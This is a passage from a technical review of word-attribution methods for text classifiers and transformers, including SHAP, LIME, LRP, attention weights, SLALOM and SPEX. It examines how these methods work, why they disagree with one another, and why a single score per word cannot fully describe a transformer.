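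The exact calculation takes $2^d$ runs for $d$ words, or over a billion for 30 words, so developers use approximations known as SHAP. KernelSHAP runs the model on a sample of word subsets and fits a weighted linear regression to the outputs. If it used every subset, the regression would return the exact Shapley values. Partition SHAP needs fewer runs because it treats groups of neighbouring tokens as units before dividing them further.

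The formula doesn't specify how to compute $v(S)$ for a text with missing words. Each gap can be filled with a fixed token, or $v(S)$ can be averaged over the words likely to appear there given the rest of the text. In "terrible customer service", the most likely word after "customer" may well be "service", so averaging would largely restore the missing word and give it a lower score than a fixed token would. Sarpong and Commey point out that a Shapley value is not fully specified unless this choice is reported with it.

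### LIME

LIME also removes random sets of words, but the regression uses different weights from KernelSHAP's. Mardaoui and Garreau set out the default procedure for a text with $d$ distinct words:

1. Draw a number $s$ between 1 and $d$, with every number equally likely.
2. Pick $s$ distinct words at random and delete every occurrence of each.
3. Run the model on what is left and record the probability of the label.
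4. Weight the sample by how much of the text survives.
5. Repeat until there are 5,000 samples, then fit a linear regression, with a small penalty on the coefficients, that predicts the probability from which words are present.

The regression coefficients are the word scores. If a sample has lost a fraction $t = s/d$ of its distinct words, its weight is

$$\psi(t) = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-t})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

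where $\nu$ is a setting called the bandwidth. At the default of 0.25, a sample that has lost a tenth of its words has a weight of 0.98, one that has lost half has 0.50, and one that has lost nine tenths has 0.02. With a bandwidth of 0.1, losing half the words reduces the weight to 0.01, so the regression depends almost entirely on lightly shortened texts.

LIME deletes all occurrences of a word together, so the three instances of "not" in Review B ("Not funny, not sad, not short: a boring film") would share one score. A transformer may treat them differently, since each has different words around it.

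For a linear model, Mardaoui and Garreau's formula multiplies the word's contribution by a constant:

$$1.36 \times \text{coefficient} \times \text{TF-IDF value}$$

The factor of 1.36 comes from the division by length, which raises the values of the remaining words when others are removed. A word that remains in a random sample has on average about 1.22 times its original value, or 1.15 times if another particular word also remains. In the regression, these combine to $3 \times 1.22 - 2 \times 1.15 = 1.36$. The factor is nearly the same for every word, so it doesn't affect the ranking.

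The derivation assumes an unlimited bandwidth, which gives every sample the same weight, and a text in which no word dominates. Mardaoui and Garreau still found a close match at the default bandwidth when they ran LIME 100 times on a document with 29 distinct words. LIME also did well on a simple rule that returned 1 if a review contained "food", or both "about" and "everything", giving those three words high scores and the others scores near zero.

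In one review that Mardaoui and Garreau used as an example, the word "came" had a negative score at a bandwidth of about 0.1 and a positive score above 0.2. This could happen if the word lowers the output in a nearly complete text but raises it in fragments. Drawing more samples would not remove this disagreement, because the scores converge to different values at each bandwidth, and Mardaoui and Garreau knew of no principled way to choose one. Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) had already shown in *Explaining the Explainer* that, in LIME for tabular data, a poor choice of settings can make an important feature disappear from the explanation.

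### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output and passes it back through the network, layer by layer, until all of it has reached the input. If unit $i$ sends $z_{ij} = x_i w_{ij}$ to unit $j$ in the layer above, then the basic rule gives unit $i$ the relevance

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{z_{ij}}{\sum_{i'} z_{i'j}}\,R_j$$

Suppose a unit has a relevance of 3 and receives 2 and −0.5 from two units below it. These add up to 1.5, so the lower units get relevances of 3 × 2/1.5 = 4 and 3 × (−0.5)/1.5 = −1. The total is still 3. If the inputs are 2 and −1.99, the same rule gives 600 and −597. A common variant therefore adds a small constant $\epsilon$ to the denominator.

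LRP takes about as much computation as gradient times input. According to Sarpong and Commey, the two methods give the same scores if the network has no bias terms, its units output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and the developer uses the $\epsilon$ variant of LRP in every layer. Transformers do not meet these conditions. Their attention layers multiply vectors by weights that also depend on the text, so researchers have had to develop special LRP rules for them.

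### Attention weights

Attention weights require no extra calculation, since the model computes them anyway. Because they sum to 1, they look like shares of importance, and researchers often coloured texts with them. In BERT, a developer has to choose among the 144 sets or combine them. One way of combining them, attention rollout, first averages the weights within each layer into a single table $A^{(\ell)}$ and then multiplies across the $L$ layers:

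$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{L} \tfrac{1}{2}\big(A^{(\ell)} + I\big)$$

Adding the identity matrix $I$ allows for the fact that each layer also passes on the vector a position already had.

*Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019) started a dispute about whether these weights explain predictions. It reported that attention weights were often uncorrelated with gradient-based scores, and that very different sets of weights could produce equivalent predictions. Jain and Wallace argued that if attention could move to other words without affecting the prediction, the original weights did not meaningfully explain it.

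Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the weights by hand, separately from the parameters that compute them. This did not show that a trained model would ever produce the alternative weights. They also argued that a prediction can have more than one valid explanation, so finding a second does not refute the first. In *Attention is not not Explanation*, they proposed four tests of their own for recurrent networks, which read a text one word at a time:

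- replace the learned attention with equal weights for all words;
- retrain with different random seeds and measure how much the attention varies;
- freeze the attention weights and use them in a simpler model;
- train a whole model to make the same predictions with different attention.

*A General Survey on Attention Mechanisms in Deep Learning* (2022) reports that the alternative weights were less useful than the learned ones. The learned weights therefore contained some information about which words mattered. This weakened Jain and Wallace's argument but did not establish that the weights were faithful explanations.

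The argument from correlation is also weaker now. *A Song of (Dis)agreement* (2022) compares several attribution methods on a transformer using Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The average τ across all the methods was 0.01 for one example text and 0.05 for another. If the other methods barely correlate among themselves, a low correlation with them is no reason to reject attention.

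A more serious objection to using attention for text classification is that the model computes its attention weights before the classification layer, so they are the same whichever label a developer wants to explain. *Contrast-CAT* (2025) reports tests that compared word rankings for different labels. Kendall's τ between the rankings was close to 1 for raw attention, attention rollout and a partial form of LRP, and below 0.05 for methods that multiply attention by its gradient. A highlight based on attention alone would look the same whether a word counted for the label or against it.

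*Improving the Faithfulness of Attention-based Explanations with Task-specific Information for Text Classification* (2021) describes a test in which Serrano and Smith removed words in order of importance and recorded how soon the label changed. In this test, attention multiplied by its gradient predicted the important words better than attention alone.

Attention can fail to distinguish success from failure in language models too. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) tested a model that was told not to use a certain word. In cases where the pressure to use the word was high, the average attention on it in the instruction was 0.012 when the model obeyed and 0.011 when it did not, and the attention on "Do not" was 0.006 in both cases. The paper describes attention as a routing signal because it shows where information comes from, not what the model does with it. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability*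 (2024), a mathematical comparison of attention with other methods, reports that others think attention's value depends on the task.

### Agreement on a linear score

On a linear score, $f(x) = b + \sum_i w_i x_i$, most of the methods return each word's contribution, $w_i x_i$. Suppose an absent word has the value 0 and removing one word doesn't change the values of the others. Deleting word $i$ then lowers the score by $w_i x_i$ no matter which other words are present, so leave-one-out and the Shapley average both give $w_i x_i$. The slope along $x_i$ is $w_i$ everywhere, so gradient times input and integrated gradients give the same product. LRP divides the score in proportion to these products, so it also returns them if there is no bias.

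LIME would also return the contributions, because its linear regression could fit the score exactly. The factor of 1.36 appears only when the values are divided by length, which breaks the assumption that other words' values stay the same.

There are a few exceptions. The gradient alone, not multiplied by the input, gives the weight $w_i$ instead of the contribution. A baseline other than zero, such as the average review, also changes the scores. Attention weights have no counterpart in a linear model, and because they are never negative, they can't show that a word counts against the label.

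### "Great" or "excellent"

The methods give different results when the effect of one word depends on another. Suppose a model gives a review a score of 1 if it contains "great" or "excellent", and 0 otherwise, and a review contains both. Deleting either word leaves the score at 1 because the other is still there, so leaving one out gives each word an attribution of 0. For Shapley values, the first of the two words to be added raises the score from 0 to 1, and the second adds nothing. Each word comes first in half the orders, so each gets 0.5.

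The gradient methods need a version of the rule that is also defined between 0 and 1. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are 1 when "great" and "excellent" are present and 0 when they are absent, one such version is $x_1 + x_2 - x_1x_2$. Its slope along $x_1$ is $1 - x_2$, which is 0 when both words are present, so gradient times input gives "great" a score of 0. Integrated gradients averages this slope along the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), where it falls steadily from 1 to 0, so it gives "great" a score of 0.5.

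The table also shows a model that requires both words, with the score $x_1x_2$. The LIME values follow from Mardaoui and Garreau's formulas for a long review.

| Method | Score per word if either word is enough | Score per word if both are necessary |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving one out | 0 | 1 |
| Gradient times input | 0 | 1 |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Shapley values | 0.5 | 0.5 |
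| LIME, unlimited bandwidth | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| LIME, default bandwidth | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| LIME, bandwidth 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |

All of these numbers are correct. Leaving one out is the right method for predicting the effect of a single edit, and it distinguishes the two models. But its scores add up to 0 for one model and 2 for the other, although both models output a score of 1. Shapley values and integrated gradients divide the 1 fairly, but their scores don't show whether deleting "great" would change the output. LIME's scores approach those from leaving one out as the bandwidth narrows, because lightly shortened reviews usually still contain the other word. The table omits LRP because its scores can depend on how a network implements the rule, not only on the network's outputs.

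### Choices that change the scores

After choosing a method, a developer must still decide how to represent a missing word. With BERT, the developer can delete the word, which moves the following words forward, or replace it with the mask token that BERT learned to fill in during pretraining. Integrated gradients requires a baseline for the entire text, which could consist of mask tokens, padding tokens or zero embeddings. The model may score each of these inputs differently. Sarpong and Commey describe work by Sturmfels and colleagues in which switching from a zero baseline to an average one could change the sign of most features' scores.

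The choice between logits and probabilities matters most for confident predictions. In Review B, deleting "boring" raises the log odds of "positive" by 2.80, but the probability rises only from 0.003 to 0.05. A probability-based score makes the word look unimportant because the model still strongly predicts "negative" from the remaining words.

With more than two labels, a word's attribution can even have opposite signs on the logit and probability scales. Suppose a word raises the logit for "sport" by 1 and the logit for "business" by 2, and those are the only likely labels. The word's attribution for "sport" is positive on the logit scale, but the word lowers the probability of "sport".

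Word attributions also depend on how the scores of word pieces are combined. If a tokenizer splits "unwatchable" into three pieces with scores of −0.3, 0.1 and −0.4, the sum is −0.6 and the average is −0.2. "Unwatchable" is therefore more negative than "dull", with a score of −0.5, if the pieces are summed, but less negative if they are averaged. Unlike averaging, summing preserves the total for the text. Methods that delete words avoid the problem if they remove all the pieces of a word together.

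### From single texts to a word list

Developers who want a global list for a transformer usually compute scores for many texts and average them by word. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, did this for a BERT-based dementia classifier that reads transcripts of people describing a picture of a cookie theft. If a word $w$ occurs $N_w$ times with scores $a_1, \dots, a_{N_w}$, its signed and absolute averages are

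$$\bar{a}(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_i a_i, \qquad \overline{|a|}(w) = \frac{1}{N_w}\sum_i |a_i|$$

The signed average shows whether the word tends to count towards or against dementia, and the absolute average shows how much it tends to count in either direction. Both are averages per occurrence, so a word does not rank high merely because it is common, as it can with the average contribution of a linear model.

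In a linear model, a word's signed and absolute averages would be the same size, because a word with a fixed weight always counts in the same direction. In a transformer they can differ. With integrated gradients, "lid" had a signed average of −0.140 and an absolute average of 0.146, so it almost always counted against dementia. "Cookies" had a signed average of 0.113 and an absolute average of 0.298. About 31% of its total score, ignoring signs, counted against dementia, although it appears in the signed list as a word that indicates dementia.

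The averages do not show which contexts produced the different signs. A word that scores +0.4 in half its occurrences and −0.4 in the other half has a signed average of 0, the same as a word that has no effect on the model's output. Its absolute average of 0.4 would distinguish it from that word, but not from one that always scored +0.4. Some of the variation in the scores for "cookies" also comes from differences between models, since Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde combined scores from five training runs with different random seeds. The word's signed average varied between runs with a standard deviation of 0.19, larger than the average itself.

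To limit the influence of rare words, Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde included only words that occurred at least ten times and in at least five transcripts on average, which left 163 words. They also dropped very short word pieces but kept longer ones such as "ing" and "tin". When they repeated the analysis with Partition SHAP, "dry" and "reach" counted towards dementia, while "drying" and "reaching" counted against it. It is hard to see what these differences could mean clinically, and they warn against treating the directions as stable linguistic evidence.

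### How much the methods disagree

Partition SHAP also gave "cookies" the opposite sign from integrated gradients. Of the 20 words at the top of the positive and negative lists from integrated gradients, 11 had the same sign under both methods, about as many as expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.362. The methods may not account for all of this disagreement, because the Partition SHAP scores came from one training run and the integrated gradients scores from five.

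Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) measured disagreement more systematically in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*. Feature agreement is the proportion of top-ranked words that two methods share, and rank agreement is the proportion that they share in the same position. For example, the lists "great, not, film" and "not, great, film" have a feature agreement of 1 and a rank agreement of one third. Krishna and colleagues trained a recurrent network to sort news articles by topic and compared six methods on the top 11 words of each text. Rank agreement was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. Across all the words, the rank correlation with other methods was 0.4 to 0.6 for LIME and 0.2 to 0.4 for KernelSHAP.

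These figures somewhat overstate the disagreement for someone who only wants to know the main words. Two lists can contain the same words in slightly different orders and still have a rank agreement near zero. A rank correlation over a whole text also counts changes in order among words whose scores are all close to zero. But feature agreement, which ignores order, was also well below 1. Even gradient and gradient times input, which differ only by a multiplication, had a feature agreement of 0.61.

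Krishna and colleagues found that, on tables of numbers, gradient times input and integrated gradients agreed strongly with each other and disagreed strongly with the plain gradient. This follows from the formulas, since the first two methods both multiply by the input. On the news articles, the gradient methods agreed more with one another than with LIME or KernelSHAP.

On the tabular data, the methods disagreed at least as much for neural networks as for logistic regression. Among models for text, Neely and Schouten (2021), in *Order in the Court*, found particularly low agreement for transformers and for tasks with pairs of texts. One would expect this if the methods differ mainly in how they handle words that affect each other. They also argued that rank correlation cannot show which method is better, since two methods can agree and both be wrong.

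Sarpong and Commey think that disagreement between two methods reveals something about the model only if the methods use the same definition of absence, baseline and other settings. They advise checking that both methods explain the same output in the same units, then comparing the baselines, then increasing the number of samples or steps until the scores settle. Any disagreement that remains is worth investigating.

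Many practitioners have no principled procedure for resolving disagreements between attribution methods. Krishna and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists, of whom 22 almost always used several methods on the same prediction and 21 had often seen them disagree. In 86% of the responses about resolving disagreements in a separate online study, participants described an arbitrary rule, such as always trusting a favourite method, or said they didn't know what to do. When participants thought the explanations from two methods disagreed and one of the methods was KernelSHAP, they chose it 66.7% of the time.

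### Current practice

Software libraries make many of these choices by default. *INTERPRETO* (Poché, Mullor and colleagues, 2025) presents a library with ten attribution methods for transformers, including LIME, KernelSHAP, leaving words out and integrated gradients. Unless the user changes the settings, the library explains logits, gives one score per word instead of one per token, and multiplies gradients by the input. The ten methods do not include attention weights or LRP, although Sarpong and Commey list attention rollout and a transformer version of LRP among the preferred methods for text.

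Poché and colleagues say that a typical explanation takes 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient calculations, and finishes in seconds. LIME originally used far more runs, with 5,000 samples. If LIME uses only 100 samples for a review with more than 100 distinct words, its regression has more coefficients than data points, and the scores could change considerably from one run to the next.

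The library also works with decoder-only language models, such as GPT-2 and Llama, in which each position can use only the tokens before it. A developer can turn such a model into a classifier by adding a classification layer at the last token, where the entire text is available. All the methods then work as they do for BERT. Alternatively, the developer can ask for the label in a prompt and use the model's score for "positive" as the next word. The developer can explain that score too, but has to decide whether to compare it with the score for "negative" and how to handle synonyms such as "favourable".

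When the input includes a prompt, the prompt words also get scores. Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde, whose BERT classifier predicts the diagnosis at a masked position in a prompt, leave these words out of their lists. This makes the lists easier to read, but the remaining scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline. If the prompt strongly affects the output, highlighting only the transcript omits part of the explanation.

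Developers who use a language model through a company's interface usually have no access to gradients, so they can only change the text and run the model again. If the interface returns the label without a probability, they can see only whether leaving out a word changes the label, and most words in a clear-cut review would get a score of zero. Sarpong and Commey consider attribution for large language models largely an open problem, partly because gradients take a lot of computation in very large models and the same prompt can produce different answers.

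They also propose a ten-item checklist for anyone who publishes attributions. It covers the output explained, the units and how the author grouped them, the baseline, the treatment of absent words, and the number of samples and random seeds. Two further items are evidence that the scores depend on what the model has learned and a measurement of the scores' faithfulness or stability.

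## Whether one score per word can describe a transformer

People tend to read a highlight as a set of predictions. If "great" has a score of 1.98, deleting it should lower the model's output by 1.98, and deleting both "great" and "film" should lower it by the sum of their scores. These predictions hold for every deletion only if the model is additive, at least for texts close to the one shown. If a transformer is not additive, a better attribution method won't help, because one number per word is too little to describe what the model does.

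### "Not good"

Negation is the simplest case. Suppose a sentiment model gives four short texts the outputs in the middle column, which are invented.

| Text | Model's output | Closest additive model |
|---|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 | 0.875 |
| good | 2 | 1.125 |
| not | −0.5 | −1.375 |
| not good | −2 | −1.125 |

"Good" raises the output by 2 on its own and lowers it by 1.5 when "not" is already present, so its Shapley value is the average, +0.25. "Not" lowers the output by 0.5 on its own and by 4 when "good" is already present, so its Shapley value is −2.25. The two values add up to −2, the output for the whole text.

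The scores are wrong as predictions about deletions. The score of +0.25 implies that deleting "good" would lower the output slightly, but deleting it raises the output from −2 to −0.5. Deleting "not" raises the output by 4, rather than the 2.25 its score implies. The highlight would show "good" as a faintly positive word, hiding its strong and opposite effects with and without "not". A linear model with fixed weights of 0.25 and −2.25 would produce the same highlight.

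No other pair of scores would work either. In an additive model, the outputs for "good" and "not" have the same sum as the outputs for "not good" and the empty text. The classifier's sums are 1.5 and −2, which differ by 3.5, so any additive model is off by at least a quarter of that, 0.875, on at least one of the four texts. The model in the last column, which uses the Shapley values and a constant of 0.875, is off by exactly that amount on all four. A third score of −3.5 for the pair "not good" would close the gap, since 2 − 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.

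### Texts that repeat one word

A transformer that has learned negation is therefore not additive. Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024), in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models*, make a stronger claim, that the architecture rules out additivity whatever the model has learned. For a transformer with one layer, the argument goes as follows:

1. The label depends on the vector at one position. The layer computes that vector from the embedding of the token there and the weighted average that attention produces.
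2. The attention weights sum to 1.
3. If a text consists of "perfect" repeated $k$ times, attention averages $k$ identical vectors with weights of $1/k$. The result is the same vector for every $k$.
4. The rest of the network therefore receives the same input for every $k$ and produces the same output.
5. An additive model outputs $b + kw$, which changes with each repetition unless the word's weight $w$ is zero.

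Adding layers doesn't help, because all positions still hold identical vectors after the first layer, so the same reasoning applies to the next. The argument also covers models with several sets of attention weights per layer and decoder-only models such as GPT-2. It also rules out additive models that give a word a different weight at each position, unless they ignore everything after the first token.

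The behaviour in step 4 is not unique to transformers. Logistic regression on TF-IDF values does the same if the developer divides each row by its Euclidean length. A text that contains only "perfect" then has a value of 1 for that word, however often the word occurs.

### Two gaps in the proof

In their proof, Leemann and colleagues treat BERT's special first token as an ordinary token, so the repeated word fills every position. In their experiments they add the special token, as BERT requires. Step 3 then fails, because attention averages the special token's vector with those of the repeated word, in proportions that depend on the length. If all tokens get equal attention, $k$ occurrences of "perfect" have a combined share of $k/(k+1)$, which is 0.50 for one occurrence, 0.91 for ten and 0.95 for twenty. The output can therefore vary with length, and the formal result does not cover BERT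 as people use it.

In principle, a model with such a token could even compute a sum. If the model attends equally to the special token and the $n$ words of a text, one coordinate of the average could hold $1/(n+1)$, from the special token, and another could hold the sum of the word weights divided by $n+1$. Dividing the second coordinate by the first gives the sum. A large enough network could approximate this division closely for all texts up to a maximum length.

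The proof also leaves out position embeddings, which encode where each token is in the text. With them, the repeated word has a different vector at each position, so the average can again change with length. Leemann and colleagues reply that the network would have to undo the softmax for every possible text, and that there are far more texts than a network of BERT's size can represent. The number of texts doesn't show that this is impossible, because the division above is a single rule that works for all of them and doesn't require the network to memorise an answer for each.

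Training may not find such a rule, because the shares of 0.91 and 0.95 are close together and the network would have to magnify smaller and smaller differences as texts get longer. Some evidence suggests that models make heavy use of a fixed first token. *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers* (2026) describes one-layer models trained on an artificial task in which they had to respond to a trigger token. At every position without a trigger, they put nearly all their attention on the first token. Models whose attention weights did not have to sum to 1 solved the task without doing so. The attention that other words draw away from the first token could carry information about length, but this experiment did not test that.

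### Learning an additive rule

Leemann and colleagues tested trained models on artificial data. They generated texts from ten words, with weights of 0.6 for "good", 1.0 for "best" and 1.5 for "perfect", the corresponding negative weights for "ok", "bad" and "worst", and zero for "the", "we", "movie" and "watch". The texts averaged 15 words, with a maximum of 30. For each text, they added up the weights to get the log odds and drew a positive or negative label with the resulting probability, so the data followed an additive rule exactly.

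They then gave the trained models texts that repeated "perfect". The correct log odds rise by 1.5 with each repetition. Simple networks without attention followed this rise with some error. BERT, GPT-2 and DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, produced almost the same output no matter how often the word occurred, and adding layers did not change this.

These test texts were very unlike the training data, in which "perfect" made up one word in twenty. On ordinary texts, the transformers came much closer to the rule's additive form. When Leemann and colleagues fitted a linear model to the outputs of a two-layer BERT on 10,000 new texts from the same source as the training data, the mean squared error was 0.28. The correct log odds of such texts have a variance of about 5.6. If BERT's outputs vary about as much, the linear model left only around 5% of their variance unexplained.

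A highlight needs even less, because it only has to describe one text and its near neighbours. If a model outputs 2.5 for one or more occurrences of "perfect", and a text contains the word ten times, deleting up to nine of them doesn't change the output. Giving each occurrence a score of zero predicts this correctly, and fails only when all ten are deleted. The proof therefore doesn't show that additive scores are inaccurate near a given text; showing that would require measurements.

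The distinction also matters for another of their tests, in which KernelSHAP gave "perfect" a score above 1.5 in short texts and below 1.5 in long ones. The transformers had not learned the true weight of 1.5. Their output hardly grew with the length of the text, so Shapley values should give each word a smaller score in a longer text. Leemann and colleagues count this as a failure to recover the true weight. That failure is a warning for scientists who hope to discover a rule in their data by explaining a model, but it is less of a problem for a developer who wants to understand the model.

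### A value and an importance for each word

Leemann and colleagues propose replacing the single score with two. Their surrogate model, SLALOM (Softmax-Linked Additive Log Odds Model), gives each word $t_i$ a value $v(t_i)$ and an importance $s(t_i)$, and computes the log odds of a text as a weighted average of the values:

$$F(t) = \sum_i \alpha_i\, v(t_i), \qquad \alpha_i = \frac{e^{s(t_i)}}{\sum_j e^{s(t_j)}}$$

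The value is the output for a text that contains only that word. The importance determines how much the word counts when others are present. Suppose "great" has a value of 3 and an importance of 2, while "the" has a value of 0.5 and an importance of −1. The exponentials of the importances are 7.39 and 0.37, so the weights are 0.953 and 0.047, and the output for "the great" is

$$0.953 \times 3 + 0.047 \times 0.5 = 2.88$$

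Deleting "the" raises the output to 3, although the word is positive by itself. Deleting "great" lowers it to 0.5.

A four-layer BERT behaved much like this in one of their examples. It gave 2.5 for both "perfect" and "perfect perfect", −2.6 for "worst", −2.5 for "worst worst", and 0.0 for "worst perfect". If the two words have equal importance, SLALOM predicts −0.05 for "worst perfect". An additive model can't match all five outputs, even with separate weights for each position. A second "perfect" adds nothing after "perfect", so in an additive model it would also add nothing after "worst", and "worst perfect" would get −2.6 instead of 0.0.

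But SLALOM cannot represent "not good" in the earlier example. A weighted average of 2 and −0.5 lies between them whatever the importances, but the model's output was −2. For the same reason, two favourable words can never produce a higher output than the more favourable one alone. SLALOM describes how much weight each word gets relative to the others, but not how one word changes the meaning of another. Leemann and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover phrases.

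In theory, a developer can find the values by running the model on each word alone and the importances by running it on pairs, which takes $2m-1$ runs for a text with $m$ distinct words. In practice this calculation is numerically unstable, so Leemann and colleagues fit SLALOM to thousands of the model's outputs instead. A fast version runs the model on random pairs of words from the text, and a slower, more accurate version runs it on copies of the text with up to five tokens deleted.

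The score used to rank words, $v(t_i)\,e^{s(t_i)}$, combines $v(t_i)$ and $s(t_i)$. It is derived from the slope of the output as a word is gradually added or removed, $\alpha_i\,(v(t_i) - F(t))$, but omits the term $F(t)$. The score can therefore have the opposite sign from the slope. In "the great", for example, "the" has a score of +0.18, although deleting it raises the output.

### SLALOM on real reviews

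The main evidence for the second number comes from a test in which Leemann and colleagues deleted up to ten random tokens and used each explanation to predict the change in the output. The accurate version of SLALOM had up to 70% less squared error than the next best method, LRP, which corresponds to about 45% less error in the units of the output. Some of the gain may come from fitting SLALOM to lightly shortened texts, whereas LIME and KernelSHAP also draw samples with most of the words missing. Fitting an ordinary linear surrogate to the same texts would show how much the second number contributes.

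SLALOM has no such advantage when the test depends only on how the words are ranked. Leemann and colleagues deleted words, starting with the highest-ranked, and measured the average drop in the output, so a higher figure is better. The table gives averages over BERT, DistilBERT and GPT-2, using the combined score for SLALOM.

| Method | Film reviews | Restaurant reviews |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0.868 | 0.854 |
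| SLALOM, accurate version | 0.866 | 0.687 |
| SLALOM, fast version | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| LRP | 0.850 | 0.788 |
| LIME | 0.731 | 0.663 |

SHAP ranks words as well as SLALOM does on film reviews and better on restaurant reviews. A ranking needs only one number per word, so there was little reason to expect a second number to help. The version of SLALOM that best predicts the size of a change is also far from the best at ranking words in restaurant reviews. But SLALOM's fast version was quicker than the other methods, taking 2 seconds per text with 5,000 samples, compared with almost 4 for LIME and 12 for SHAP.

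Leemann and colleagues also compared SLALOM's values with the weights of a naive Bayes classifier, a bag-of-words model that weights a word by how much more often it occurs in one class than in the other. For the fast version of SLALOM, the rank correlation was 0.62 for BERT and GPT-2 and 0.69 for DistilBERT. The accurate version had lower correlations, between 0.47 and 0.60, and LIME matched the fast version on BERT and DistilBERT. The comparison treats the naive Bayes weights as a stand-in for the unknown correct scores, but there may be good reasons for a transformer to depart from word counts. The correlations mostly suggest that these transformers and a bag-of-words model rank many words similarly.

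An example from Leemann and colleagues' code repository shows what readers can learn from the two numbers. In a BERT classifier for film reviews, words such as "somehow", "maybe", "however" and even "surprised" had high importance and strongly negative values. They changed the label of a positive review to negative with four small edits, which included adding some of these words and left the review's content essentially the same.

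### Scores for pairs and phrases

Negation requires scores for combinations of words. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Her acting never fails to impress". The favourable effect comes from "never" and "fails" together, but single-word methods give each word a positive score, which is puzzling because both are usually negative.

The difficulty is the number of word combinations. A text of 30 words has 435 pairs, and one of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. Older methods consider every combination up to a chosen size, and Kang and colleagues put the practical limit for these methods at about 20 words.

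SPEX relies on the observation that only a few combinations usually matter. It writes the model's output as a sum of terms, one for each set of words $S$:

$$f(M) = \sum_S (-1)^{|S \cap M|}\, F(S)$$

Here $M$ is the set of words that the developer has masked. A term changes sign each time the developer masks one of its words. For "not good", the terms are −0.125 for the constant, 0.125 for "good", −1.125 for "not" and −0.875 for the pair, which add up to −2. Masking "good" changes the sign of its own term and the pair's, so the sum becomes −0.5, as in the table at the start. Without the pair's term, the formula gives the closest additive model, with its error of 0.875.

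Kang and colleagues find the few large terms without trying every set of words. They choose the masks according to an error-correcting code, the kind used to reconstruct a message from a noisy signal, and then use the pattern of changes in the output to identify the sets of words responsible.

SPEX was tested on a DistilBERT sentiment classifier with 160 film reviews, from eight words to about 2,000, and on two question-answering datasets. Words were masked at random, and each explanation was judged by how well it reproduced the model's output on the masked text. For long texts, SPEX did up to about 20% better than single-word scores. Because random masks hide about half the words, this measures accuracy on fragments of a review rather than on nearly complete text.

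Kang and colleagues gave GPT-4o mini a trolley problem in which the trolley was heading away from the people on the track. The model still chose the wrong answer 92% of the time. SHAP gave the most negative scores to the two occurrences of "trolley". SPEX found a negative interaction that combined those two occurrences with "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the puzzle. With only the SHAP scores, a reader could not have distinguished this from a negative response to the word "trolley" in any context.

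SPEX needs to run the model tens of thousands of times to produce such an explanation for a single text. Butler, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) reduced this by a factor of ten in *ProxySPEX* by assuming that when a large combination of words matters, smaller ones within it usually matter too. Their method fits decision trees to the model's outputs for masked texts, then extracts the important combinations from the trees. It still needs thousands of runs, about as many as LIME's default of 5,000.

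Combinations are also harder to display and interpret. Colouring a text shows only one number per word, and Kang and colleagues say that going through interactions by hand can be slow. Some interactions are also trivial. *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) applies pair scores to the language model Gemma 3 and highlights "chest" with "ct", a meaningful phrase in a prompt about radiology, but also "class" with "ify", which are two pieces of one word.

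### What a score allows a developer to infer

The "not good" example suggests that a word's score may reveal little about what would happen if the word changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a general version of this for methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Completeness means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity means that if the model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties.

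Suppose a developer uses a feature's score to decide whether increasing the feature slightly would raise or lower the output. Let the specificity be the worst-case chance of a correct answer among models whose output rises, and the sensitivity the worst-case chance among those whose output falls. For any complete and linear method, Bilodeau and colleagues showed that

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

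Tossing a coin achieves 0.5 + 0.5, so no rule based on the score has a better guarantee than guessing.

A score that satisfies completeness need not describe the model's behaviour near the input. Consider two models with one feature, where the baseline is 0 and the input is 1. The first model's output rises steadily from 0 to 1. The second's rises from 0 to 1.5 at the halfway point and then falls to 1. Completeness gives the feature a score of 1 in both cases because the total change in output is the same, but at the input the first model's output is rising and the second's is falling. The plain gradient, which does not satisfy completeness, would distinguish the two models.

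The theorem applies only to classes of models flexible enough to contain such alternatives, which include neural networks but not linear models. It also requires features that can take more than a few values, so it does not directly apply to words that are either present or absent. But a similar problem arises with just two words. If "good" has a Shapley value of 0.25, adding it could have an effect of −1.5 when "not" is present and +2 when "not" is absent, the reverse, or 0.25 in both cases. A reader therefore cannot tell from the score alone what deleting "good" from the full text would do.

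These are worst cases, and the methods might do better on trained models. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks for each. Integrated gradients and SHAP performed close to guessing in almost all the experiments. Gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on tables, but no method did on images. They did not test text. They advise deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. For images this can take thousands of runs, but a developer who wants to know whether deleting "good" would change a label can delete the word and run the classifier once.

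*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for single features can fail even for simple functions that involve only one group of correlated features. It proposes scoring groups of features instead. In the negation example, "not good" would get a single score of −2, which correctly predicts the effect of deleting the phrase. But the developer has to choose the groups, and the score doesn't show what would happen if only "not" were deleted.

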